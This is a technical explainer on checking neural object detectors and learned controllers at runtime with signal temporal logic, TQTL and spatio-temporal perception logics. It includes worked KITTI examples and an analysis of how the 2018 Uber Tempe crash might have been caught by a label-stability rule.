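# Temporal Logic Runtime Monitoring of Neural Perception and Learned Controllers

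## Object detectors, temporal logic and runtime monitors

Runtime monitoring of neural perception checks the outputs of a vehicle's or robot's neural networks against predefined rules while the machine is operating. Typical rules are that an object in the middle of the camera image must not vanish from one frame to the next, or that an object labeled as a cyclist must not be relabeled as a car. Engineers usually write such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at which times, so that a program can evaluate them on a stream of data. The approach comes from monitoring control systems, where the data are a few measured quantities such as speed or temperature. Perception is harder to monitor because the number of objects in view keeps changing and the correct labels are not available during operation.

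### From sensor to planner

In the classic design, perception is a chain of modules. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. An object detector, today a neural network, takes an image or a cloud of lidar points and outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a bounding box (the rectangle or cuboid enclosing the object), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1.

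Many detectors process each image independently, so a second module, the tracker, works out which detections belong to the same physical object and gives them a common label, the track identifier. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitoring tool and pairs the detector YOLO with the tracker SORT. SORT follows each object with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and motion from noisy measurements. Fusion merges the results from different sensors, before or after tracking depending on the design. The planner then predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path for the vehicle.

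A frame is one time-stamped set of these outputs, and the object stream is the sequence of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The second frame has the time stamp 0.04 seconds and contains three objects with the identifiers 1, 2 and 3. Object 2 has the class "cyclist" with probability 0.57.

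Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the robotaxi company's move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. Some competitors go further and use a single "end-to-end" network from sensor data to driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised that approach as a source of risk, though Waymo has a commercial interest in this view. Waymo's own design keeps explicit objects, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network fuses the sensor data and outputs objects and semantic attributes alongside embeddings, which are vectors of numbers without a fixed human-readable meaning. The company gives safety validation during the drive as one reason for keeping the objects, and a separate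 onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory. A pure end-to-end network produces no object list, so a monitor cannot apply object-level rules to its output.

### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that reads such a stream during operation and returns a verdict on it, frame by frame or with a short delay. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a software library for building monitors, describes them as part of a larger scheme called runtime assurance. In this scheme, the monitor detects the anomaly and a recovery mechanism brings the system back to safe, possibly degraded, operation.

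The monitor normally has no access to ground truth, which in practice means boxes and classes that people have drawn by hand and exists only for recorded test data. The monitor can therefore raise a false alarm when perception was good enough, or miss a failure and give no warning when perception was wrong. Loosening a rule reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. The right balance depends on what the vehicle does with a warning. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a line to a log file, but much more if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

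Some monitors use trained models instead of hand-written rules. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor in which a trained model uses statistics of a lidar detector's internal activations over a sequence of frames to estimate whether the detector has missed an object. Temporal-logic rules are attractive because a person can read them and see exactly what they forbid.

### Temporal operators and robustness

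Signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual starting point. Its atoms are comparisons such as "gap > 5 metres" on real-valued signals, and it joins them with "and", "or", "not" and operators that carry a time interval:

- "Always in [a, b]": the condition holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- "Eventually in [a, b]": it holds at some moment in that interval.
- "φ until ψ in [a, b]": ψ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ holds at every moment from now up to that one.

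STL can return a robustness value, a number whose sign gives the true-or-false verdict and whose size gives the margin. The robustness of "x > c" is x − c. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Other definitions exist, but this one is the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), which also notes that a value of exactly 0 is inconclusive.

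Suppose a car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead once a second and gets five readings.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Margin for "gap > 5" | +7 | +4 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Margin for "gap < 8" | −4 | −1 | +1 | +4 | +2 |

"Always in [0, 4], gap > 5" has the robustness min(7, 4, 2, −1, 1) = −1. The car broke the rule, and its smallest gap was one metre below the limit. "Eventually in [3, 4], gap > 5" has the robustness max(−1, 1) = +1, so the gap recovered in time.

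To compute the robustness of "gap > 5 until gap < 8, in [0, 4]", a monitor first calculates a value for each second, which is the smaller of the margin for "gap < 8" at that second and the lowest margin for "gap > 5" at any earlier second. At second 3 this value is min(4, min(7, 4, 2)) = 2. The five values are −4, −1, +1, +2 and −1, and the robustness is the largest of them, +2.

Operators can also nest. "Always in [0, 3], eventually in [0, 1], gap > 5" allows the gap to dip as long as it recovers within a second. For the same five readings that violated the strict rule, the inner maxima are 7, 4, 2 and 1. Their minimum is +1, so the readings satisfy this relaxed rule.

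The value of "always" is the minimum over all readings, so the worst reading sets it at −1, however many good readings there are. This is right for a safety distance. But if a neural detector drops an object in one frame out of fifty, taking the minimum is likely to cause false alarms unless the rule includes some tolerance, as the nested formula does.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's driving software, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

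The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the collision. The fault was in how the software used classification to predict paths. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class, such as a vehicle following its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as stationary.

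| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | none, counts as a new object | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lost | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle, unchanged | in use | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | lost at each change | alternates between static and left lane |
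| 2.6 | bicycle | lost | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle, unchanged | in use | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | lost | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lost | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

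The death had other causes besides flickering labels. The NTSB named the safety operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even when the label held steady, the system wrongly predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

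Even so, the flicker could be detected from the outputs without ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues open their paper with this crash and propose requiring that a new object get a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. On the NTSB's timeline, a monitor checking this rule would have raised an alarm at least 3.8 seconds before impact, or 5.2 seconds before if the radar's first label counts. At 3.8 seconds, the car was a little over 70 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Without exceeding the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres.

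That calculation makes two assumptions that favor the monitor. The first is that the vehicle would have braked hard for an inconsistent label. Such labels are common. In the KITTI example above, a cyclist becomes a pedestrian in the third frame, after less than a tenth of a second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore suggest a looser rule that requires the right class in, say, four frames out of five. The second assumption is that the object kept one track identifier when its class changed. If a tracker issues a new identifier each time, the rule is applied to a series of short-lived objects, and none of them changes class.

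A monitor checking a badly chosen rule would have reported no violation. For example, the rule "whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, the car slows down within a second" would have held throughout, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that every request must receive an answer within five time units. A recording without any requests satisfies that rule with a robustness of +1.

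According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software so that it still uses an object's earlier positions after reclassifying the object. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The revision included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the tracking history contributed.

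### Why per-frame scores miss this

Developers mostly rate detectors by mean average precision (mAP). *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset paper that follows the protocol of the nuScenes driving benchmark, describes the calculation. For each class, the evaluation ranks detections by confidence and matches each one to an unmatched ground-truth box within a set distance. Detections with no match count as false positives. The evaluation then plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found), and mAP summarizes these curves by averaging over classes and distance thresholds.

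This procedure doesn't connect one frame with the next, so shuffling the frames would not change the score. In the Tempe sequence, mAP would have counted a missed pedestrian in every frame, which would have lowered the score by about the same amount whether the wrong label kept changing or stayed the same. Five seconds of one object would also have very little effect on an average over a whole dataset.

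mAP is insensitive to some errors in timing and motion. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) deleted the first five detections of every object from a standard detector's output. mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average detection delay, by their measure, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), removing the component that handles motion over time leaves mAP at 0.298 but lowers the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in velocity and orientation, by 0.045.

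*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) proposed a score that does cover multiple frames, measuring interrupted trajectories and jittering boxes, and tracking benchmarks have their own. But all these scores compare outputs with ground truth, so they can be used to rate a detector before deployment but not to monitor it on the road. A rule for runtime monitoring must be testable on the outputs alone, as the rule about stable classes is.

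### Why plain STL is not enough

STL can express that rule well enough for one object. The object's class becomes a numeric signal, and the formula requires that signal to stay constant. Three objects need three copies of the formula.

An STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals, so one written for three objects cannot cover a fourth that drives into view. An engineer could reserve fifty slots and mark the unused ones as empty, but when a cyclist leaves and a parked car takes over the slot, the monitor compares the two as if they were the same object and reports a change of class. A rule about pairs of objects, for example that no two boxes of the same class may coincide, would need 1,225 copies for fifty slots, and a fifty-first object would still go unchecked. Balakrishnan and colleagues also say that STL can handle a fixed number of objects per frame but not arbitrarily many, and that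 it cannot compare objects in different frames.

STL remains useful for specifying the behaviour of the vehicle as a whole, such as its distance to the car ahead. Requirements on perception itself apply to every object in a frame, and Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds a quantifier to express this.

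## Timed Quality Temporal Logic: rules about detected objects across frames

A single formula in Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) can cover any number of objects that a detector outputs in a frame and can compare the same object across frames. Adel Dokhanchi, Heni Ben Amor, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Georgios Fainekos introduced the logic in 2018. Their 2020 patent application, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, defines its syntax and semantics.

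### The object stream and its attributes

TQTL formulas access the object stream through two functions. SO ("set of objects") returns the identifiers of the objects in a frame, and the retrieve function R returns one attribute of one object. Fainekos and colleagues illustrate both with a stream of three frames.

| Frame | Objects (identifier, class, confidence) | SO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, car, 0.9) | {1} |
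| 1 | (1, car, 0.9), (2, car, 0.8) | {1, 2} |
| 2 | (2, pedestrian, 0.9), (3, car, 0.95) | {2, 3} |

If D(1) stands for frame 1, then SO(D(1)) is {1, 2} and R(D(1), 2).Class is "car". In the next frame, object 1 is absent, object 3 is new, and object 2's class has changed from "car" to "pedestrian". Detectors have different output formats, so engineers have to write SO and R separately for each detector. The formulas mostly use two abbreviations, C(x, id) for the class of object id in frame x and P(x, id) for its confidence.

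### Freeze quantifiers

TQTL builds on Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (TPTL), which Alur and Henzinger (1994), in *A really temporal logic*, designed for specifying real-time systems. Their new device was the freeze quantifier. Writing "x." in front of a formula stores the current time in the variable x, and any later part of the formula can then refer to x. The rule that an alarm must follow every fault within 10 time units becomes

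□ x. ( fault → ◇ y. ( alarm ∧ y ≤ x + 10 ) )

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The variable x is the time of the fault, y is the time of the alarm, and the last comparison limits the gap between them.

STL's intervals would work equally well for this rule, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the rules for rewriting interval operators as freeze formulas. The freeze quantifier becomes necessary when a formula needs data from the stored moment. "Eventually in [0, 2]" limits how much time may pass but doesn't name the starting frame, so the formula cannot refer to an object's confidence in that frame. With x stored, P(x, id) gives that confidence.

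TQTL's variables hold frame numbers. Its successors also measure time in seconds. Balakrishnan and colleagues use separate variables for times and frame numbers, while Hekmatnejad and colleagues store one variable and derive both the elapsed seconds and the elapsed frames from it. When the frame rate varies, the same number of frames can span different lengths of time. Five frames take 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second and 0.5 seconds at 10. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules uses both measures to forbid an object's confidence from falling by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 per second during the first second. The formula freezes the variable x once and calculates the frame rate by dividing the frames since x by the seconds since x.

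### Quantifiers and predicates

TPTL has no construct for objects. TQTL adds the quantifiers ∃id@x, "for some object in frame x", and ∀id@x, "for every object in frame x". They range over the objects that SO returns, so the same formula works for any number of objects. A rule about pairs needs only two quantifiers, but the monitor still has to check every pair, so the shorter formula does not reduce computation.

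A frame with no detected objects vacuously satisfies any "for every object" rule. A detector that never outputs anything therefore satisfies every rule of this form, and a monitor can flag a lost object only if the detector found it in another frame.

The smallest parts of a formula are predicates, which compare an attribute with a constant, such as C(x, id) = Cyclist or P(x, id) > 0.7. Engineers can define others, such as predicates on the distance between the centres of two boxes. A predicate is false if the object is not in the frame in question.

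### Building a rule about a cyclist

Fainekos and colleagues require that a confidently detected cyclist stay a cyclist for the next five frames, with a slightly lower minimum confidence. The condition that triggers the rule concerns an object in frame x:

C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7

In a later frame y, the same object must satisfy

C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6

The rule applies only while x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5. Adding the quantifiers gives the whole formula:

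□ x. ∀id@x, ( (C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y. ( (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) )

The gap between the two thresholds keeps small fluctuations in confidence around 0.7 from causing an alarm. The formula needs no ground truth because it compares the detector's output only with earlier output from the same detector. However, it raises an alarm when a cyclist leaves the frame, since a missing object fails the condition on y. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid such alarms in a similar rule by applying it only to objects away from the image edges.

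Fainekos and colleagues ran the neural detector SqueezeDet on a KITTI recording of a cyclist and evaluated this formula. The recording violated it because the detector reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85, but a pedestrian at the cyclist's position. For a planner that can cope with such a switch, they propose a looser formula, which also accepts a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 whose box centre lies less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's earlier one. The recording satisfies this version, according to the granted patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023). However, a real pedestrian walking past would also satisfy it, even if the detector had lost the cyclist altogether.

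### Six frames from KITTI

Hekmatnejad and colleagues print the complete SqueezeDet output for six KITTI frames, numbered 0 to 5 and covering 0.2 seconds. Two of the identifiers are enough to test the class rule from the discussion of the Tempe crash, that a new object gets a class within one second and keeps it until the object disappears. The pixel ranges give the left and right edges of each box.

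| Frame | Time (s) | Identifier 2 | Pixels | Identifier 3 | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | cyclist, 0.75 | 479–690 | pedestrian, 0.63 | 522–632 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist, 0.57 | 493–699 | pedestrian, 0.64 | 877–972 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian, 0.65 | 511–724 | pedestrian, 0.64 | 911–1001 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist, 0.59 | 493–705 | pedestrian, 0.72 | 541–649 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian, 0.80 | 551–658 | not present | |
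| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist, 0.62 | 506–695 | pedestrian, 0.68 | 552–669 |

SqueezeDet attaches a class to every detection, so the part of the rule about unclassified objects never applies here. The rest comes down to

□ x. ∀id@x, □ y. ( present(y, id) → C(y, id) = C(x, id) )

where present(y, id) is true if frame y contains the identifier. Object 2 is a cyclist in frames 0 and 1 and a pedestrian in frame 2, so the stream violates the rule after 0.08 seconds. The box hardly moves between frames 1 and 2, which suggests that the detector really did relabel the same object.

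This verdict depends on how one reads the English sentence. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formula forbids any change to an object's class once it has one. The sentence could also mean that the classifier has a full second to settle on a class. A 0.2-second recording could not violate that version, however often the label changed.

### Four frames in five

Designers decide how long a misclassification may last, and the project poster *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* lists this among its motivating questions. The looser version of the class rule, which requires the right class in four frames out of five, needs ground truth as written. A monitor on the road can use only a class that the detector has already given. For example, if an object is labeled as a cyclist in one frame, the monitor can require that label in at least four of the five frames starting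 with that frame.

TQTL has no operator that counts frames. The formula can instead forbid two wrong frames in the same window, since at most one frame is then wrong:

□ x. ∀id@x, ( C(x, id) = Cyclist → □ y. □ z. ( (y < z ∧ z ≤ x + 4) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∨ C(z, id) = Cyclist) ) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", and y < z abbreviates "not z ≤ y". The rule allows a wrong label in every fourth frame, or about six a second at 25 frames per second. A permanent change of class still violates the rule at the second wrong frame, so the tolerance delays the warning by only 0.04 seconds.

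Across the six KITTI frames, object 2 has the labels cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist. The two complete five-frame windows, frames 0 to 4 and frames 1 to 5, each contain three cyclist labels, so the stream violates the relaxed rule too.

But the label in frame 4 may be wrong. In the other five frames, the box of object 2 is more than 180 pixels wide. In frame 4 it is 107 pixels wide and almost coincides with the box that had identifier 3 one frame earlier. The narrow box also appears inside the cyclist's box in frames 0, 3 and 5, so it may well be a duplicate detection of the rider. But the table numbers it as a separate object, so frame 4 should list it as object 3 and have no object 2.

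With that correction, object 2 has one wrong label, in frame 2, and one gap, in frame 4. The formula still reports a violation because C(y, id) = Cyclist is false for a missing object, so the gap counts as a wrong frame. If an engineer adds "or the object is not present" to the last part of the formula, the stream passes. The strict rule fails in either case because of frame 2, while the relaxed rule's result depends on the tracker and on how the formula treats gaps.

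### The quality value

TQTL returns a quality value as well as a verdict. This value works like robustness in STL. Comparisons with no natural margin, such as those between classes, have infinite values.

| Part of a formula | Quality value |
|---|---|
| C(x, id) = Cyclist | +∞ if the object is in frame x with this class, otherwise −∞ |
| P(x, id) > c | the confidence minus c, or −∞ if the object is not in frame x |
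| x ≤ y + n | +∞ if true, −∞ if false |
| x. φ | the value of φ with the current frame number stored in x |
| ∃id@x, φ | the largest value of φ over all objects in frame x |
| ¬φ ("not φ") | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") | as in STL, except that φ must also hold in the frame where ψ comes true |

The other operators follow from these. "And" and "always" work as in STL, "for every object" takes the smallest value over the objects, and "if A then B" takes the larger of −A and B. A stream satisfies a formula only if the value is above 0, so a value of exactly 0 counts as a violation.

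Take the cyclist rule with the thresholds 0.7 and 0.6, applied to object 2 in frame 0 with its identifiers as recorded. The triggering condition has the value min(+∞, 0.75 − 0.7) = +0.05. The requirement for the later frames has the following values, starting with frame 0 itself:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.15 | −0.03 | −∞ | −0.01 | −∞ | +0.02 |

The smallest is −∞, so the whole implication has the value max(−0.05, −∞) = −0.05. Every other detection in the six frames gives a positive value, so −0.05 is also the result for the stream.

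This score is surprisingly mild for an object that twice stops being labeled a cyclist, because it measures the smallest change to the data that would make the rule hold. Had the confidence in frame 0 been slightly more than 0.05 lower, the rule would not have applied to this detection. With a confidence of 0.95 in frame 0, the same loss of the cyclist label would score −0.25. If the label had stayed "cyclist" throughout and only the small dips in frames 1 and 3 remained, the score would be −0.03. The quality value is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an error is, although it can show how close a stream came to satisfying the formula.

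Mixing units makes the quality value even harder to interpret. The looser formula of Fainekos and colleagues combines a distance in pixels with a confidence. A pedestrian one pixel too far away contributes −1, which is larger in magnitude than any confidence margin. An engineer has to rescale such terms before ranking violations by quality value. The later logics of Balakrishnan and colleagues and of Hekmatnejad and colleagues have only true-or-false verdicts.

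### Dependence on track identifiers

Every formula that follows an object through time assumes that the object's identifier is correct. Fainekos and colleagues call this assumption necessary, and they matched the objects in their KITTI recordings by hand. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also assigned identifiers by hand, but note that some objects in their six frames are not tracked correctly. On a moving vehicle, a tracker has to assign the identifiers, and its mistakes directly affect the monitor's verdicts.

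The identifier switch in frame 4 can look like a class change, and it also produces a false drop in confidence. Object 2's confidence falls from 0.80 in frame 4 to 0.62 in frame 5, which violates the rule against losing more than a tenth within two seconds, but the two values belong to different boxes. The drop from 0.75 to 0.57 between frames 0 and 1 is a real violation.

Identifier 3 shows the opposite effect. Between frames 0 and 1 it jumps from the narrow box near the cyclist to a pedestrian about 350 pixels farther right, and in frame 3 it jumps back. Both boxes have the class "pedestrian", so the jumps do not violate the class rule.

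The pedestrian on the right has the identifiers 4, 3, 3 and 5 in frames 0 to 3. If the detector had relabeled this person as a car between frames 0 and 1, the class rule would not have compared the two labels, because the identifier also changed. The change of identifier can also trigger a false alarm under another of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules, which requires a new object to remain present for two more frames. Object 4 is missing from frame 1, which breaks this rule even though the person is still in view.

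Identifier 4 then reappears in frame 3, assigned to a car. The English version of the class rule would allow this, since the rule applies to an object only until the object disappears. The formula has no such limit, so it counts this as a change from pedestrian to car. Hekmatnejad and colleagues keep their formulas short by assuming that the detector never loses an object, but that assumption fails on this recording.

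Mixed-up identifiers can also keep a rule from applying. Hekmatnejad and colleagues test the requirement that if an object leaves on the right side of the image and reappears within the next second, it must reappear on the right. Identifier 3 disappears in frame 4 and comes back in frame 5 near the middle of the image. The rule still holds because it covers only objects that were moving right before they vanished, and identifier 3 had moved left when it jumped from one box to another.

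As a substitute for identifiers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose matching a detection with any earlier object of the same class whose box overlaps it. This works for rules about confidence if the frame rate is high enough, but not for rules about class changes, because a relabeled object no longer matches its earlier detection. Without the same-class condition, the monitor would report a class change in the KITTI example even though the detector still outputs the cyclist, because the narrow pedestrian box in frame 3 overlaps the cyclist's box from frame 0. Telling these cases apart requires the amount of overlap and the shape of the boxes, which TQTL can't express because it has no operators for regions of an image.

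## Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic: rules about position, overlap and shape

Two extensions of TQTL treat every bounding box as a region, so formulas can use the intersection or union of two boxes and measure the result. Without regions, TQTL cannot express that one object hides another, or that an object's new box does not overlap its previous one. Predicates on the distance between box centres cannot replace regions, because whether two boxes with centres 100 pixels apart overlap depends on their size.

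Balakrishnan and colleagues' tool PerceMon uses Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), which adds bounding boxes, their unions and complements, and functions for area and distance. Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which also has operators that combine an object's boxes from several frames and covers three-dimensional boxes. Both logics take their region operators from S4u, a logic of topological spaces.

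Hekmatnejad and colleagues found earlier logics for space and time unsuitable for object streams. SpaTeL divides an image into quadrants, and SSTL represents space as a graph of places with distances between them. Both are useful for finding patterns spread over an area, but even SSTL, the more expressive of the two, cannot be used to state whether an object overlaps itself from one frame to the next. STSL combines STL with S4u but has no quantifier over objects.

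### Boxes as sets of points

In S4u, a region is a set of points, and the largest region (the "universe") is the whole image here. Two overlapping boxes in frame 3 of the KITTI example can illustrate the operators. Box A, a "car" with identifier 4, extends from 926 to 1004 pixels across and 107 to 302 down. Box B, a pedestrian with identifier 5, extends from 938 to 998 pixels across and 118 to 332 down.

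| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| interior(A) | A without its edges |
| closure(A) | A with its edges |
| complement(A) | the rest of the image |
| A ⊓ B (intersection) | the rectangle 938–998 across, 118–302 down |
| A ⊔ B (union) | A plus a strip of B, 30 pixels high, below it |
| nonempty(A ⊓ B) | true |

The "nonempty" operator, written in the papers as a boxed ∃, turns a region into a true-or-false statement that the rest of the formula can use. It can also test for inclusion, because A lies inside B if A ⊓ complement(B) is empty.

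Interior and closure matter when boxes touch. If two boxes share only an edge, their intersection is a line segment, so it is not empty, but their interiors do not intersect. A rule against overlap should use the interiors if contact is acceptable.

In the KITTI example, the intersection covers 86% of the pedestrian's box, so the "car" is probably a second detection of the same person. Under one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules, if a pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8, it must stay above 0.7 for the next second, and the pedestrian's box must not overlap any other. The six frames satisfy this rule only vacuously, because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8. On a busy pavement the rule would cause constant false alarms, since people walking past each other overlap in the image.

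### Regions across several frames

STPL has a second version of each temporal operator that works on regions. The spatial "always", □ˢ, intersects an object's boxes over a period, and the spatial "eventually", ◇ˢ, joins them. If σ(id) stands for the box of object id, the following two formulas look similar but differ in meaning:

- □ nonempty(σ(id)): the object has a box in every frame.
- nonempty(□ˢ σ(id)): at least one point of the image lies inside all of the object's boxes.

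A car that drives across the whole image satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also limit the second formula to the next three frames, which makes it a test of whether the camera's frame rate is high enough.

The spatial "next", ○ˢ, returns a region from the following frame, which is useful for a rule about occlusion. Suppose a confidently detected object a, far from the image borders, is missing from the next frame. Some other object b must then have hidden it:

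nonempty(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ∨ nonempty(σ(a) ⊓ ○ˢ σ(b))

In words, b's box overlaps a's last known box either now or in the next frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used a rule of this kind to find errors in KITTI's human labels. But the rule accepts any overlap, however small. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian standing in front of a parked car, the car's box overlaps the pedestrian's last known box, so the monitor reports nothing.

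### Areas, distances and offsets

Both logics can measure boxes with four functions:

- Area gives the size of a region, including a union or intersection.
- Dist (ED in STQL) gives the straight-line distance between a reference point of one box and a reference point of another. The reference points are the leftmost, rightmost, topmost and bottommost points and the centre.
- Lat gives a reference point's lateral offset, which in an image is its distance from the left edge.
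- Lon gives its longitudinal offset, which in an image is its distance from the top edge.

For some rules about traffic, Hekmatnejad and colleagues ignore height and project the scene onto the ground, with the vehicle at the origin. Lat then gives the distance to the side, and Lon gives the distance ahead.

Rules about shape are harder to write. The "car" in the table above is 78 pixels wide and 195 pixels high, an unlikely shape for a car. STPL can compare an area with a multiple of another area, but it can compare distances only with fixed numbers. A rule such as "a car's box is at most twice as high as it is wide" therefore needs an additional function, which STPL allows engineers to define.

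### A car's box must overlap itself

Hekmatnejad and colleagues require a frame rate high enough for every detected car's box to overlap itself for at least three frames and by at least 10% of its area. In STPL, F − x is the number of frames since x. Writing "∀a@x" stores the frame as well as the object, so σ(a) remains the box from frame x, while a variable without "@" refers to the current frame. The rule becomes

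□ ∀a@x, ( (C(a) = Car ∧ new(a)) → □ ( (1 ≤ F − x ∧ F − x ≤ 3) → ∀b, ( b = a → Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(b)) ) ) )

where new(a) means that the previous frame did not contain a. Read aloud: "Whenever a car appears, then in each of the next three frames in which it is present, at least 10% of its box lies inside its first box."

The car with the identifier 1 has these boxes in frames 0 and 3:

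| | Across | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 0 | 58–220 | 151–287 |
| Frame 3 | 56–216 | 139–266 |
| Intersection | 58–216 | 151–266 |

The intersection has an area of 158 × 115 = 18,170 pixels, and the box in frame 3 has an area of 160 × 127 = 20,320 pixels. The ratio is 0.89, far above the limit. The limit is very loose, because a box of this width could move sideways by 144 pixels and still satisfy it. The rule also covers only the first three frames after a car appears, so it misses any later jump.

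Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six frames satisfy the requirement. This is true for cars, but their printed formula leaves out the condition C(a) = Car, so it applies to every object. Identifier 3, a pedestrian, violates the printed formula because its boxes in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap.

### Every 3D box must contain a lidar point

A detector that reports a solid object close to the vehicle should normally have at least one lidar point inside the object's box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues name this as a basic sanity check, and for a related rule they define a function E(a), which is true if the box of a is empty. The simplest version of the check is

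□ ∀a, ¬E(a)

or "In every frame, every object's box contains at least one lidar point." The rule compares the box with raw sensor data, so it needs neither ground truth nor track identifiers.

Occlusion causes false alarms, however. In a sequence from the nuScenes dataset, one car disappears behind another for two frames. Its box remains in the data, although it contains no lidar points and the cameras cannot see the car either. Keeping the box is sensible behaviour for a tracker, so the rule should cover only visible objects:

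□ ∀a, ( visible(a) → ¬E(a) )

Even this version is too strict for some scenes. In another nuScenes sequence, a car visible in the camera image has no lidar points in one frame and several in the next. A limit on distance would help, because lidar beams spread out and can miss small or distant objects.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' own rule concerns pairs of cars that are one to six metres to the left of the vehicle and driving in the same direction. If one car hides the other, the hidden car's box must stay empty until both are visible again. But the printed formula applies to each pair in both orders, so it requires each car's box to be empty while the other's is not, which no data can satisfy.

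### Objects must not jump

Objects in the real world do not "teleport", so an object's boxes in consecutive frames should overlap. Balakrishnan and colleagues set the minimum at 30%. In STPL notation, with ○ for "in the next frame, if there is one", the rule is

□ ∀a@x, ○ ∀b, ( b = a → Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(b)) )

The formula requires that whenever an object in one frame is still present in the next, at least 30% of its new box lies inside its old one.

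Balakrishnan and colleagues look back from the current frame instead of forward, which makes little difference. More seriously, their printed formula uses "there is an object b" where the version above uses "for every object b". Any object other than a makes the condition b = a false and the implication true, so the printed formula holds whenever the previous frame contains another object, however far a has jumped.

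With "for every", the rule finds both jumps of identifier 3 in the KITTI example, which the class rule had missed.

But the jump rule misses identifier 2's switch from the cyclist to the narrow pedestrian box in frame 4. The narrow box lies entirely inside the cyclist's previous box, so the overlap is 100%. Intersection over union, a common measure in computer vision, is more sensitive to such changes. It divides the area of the intersection by the area of the union and equals 1 only if the boxes are identical.

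| Frames compared, identifier 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the later box inside the earlier one | 91% | 87% | 87% | 100% | 49% |
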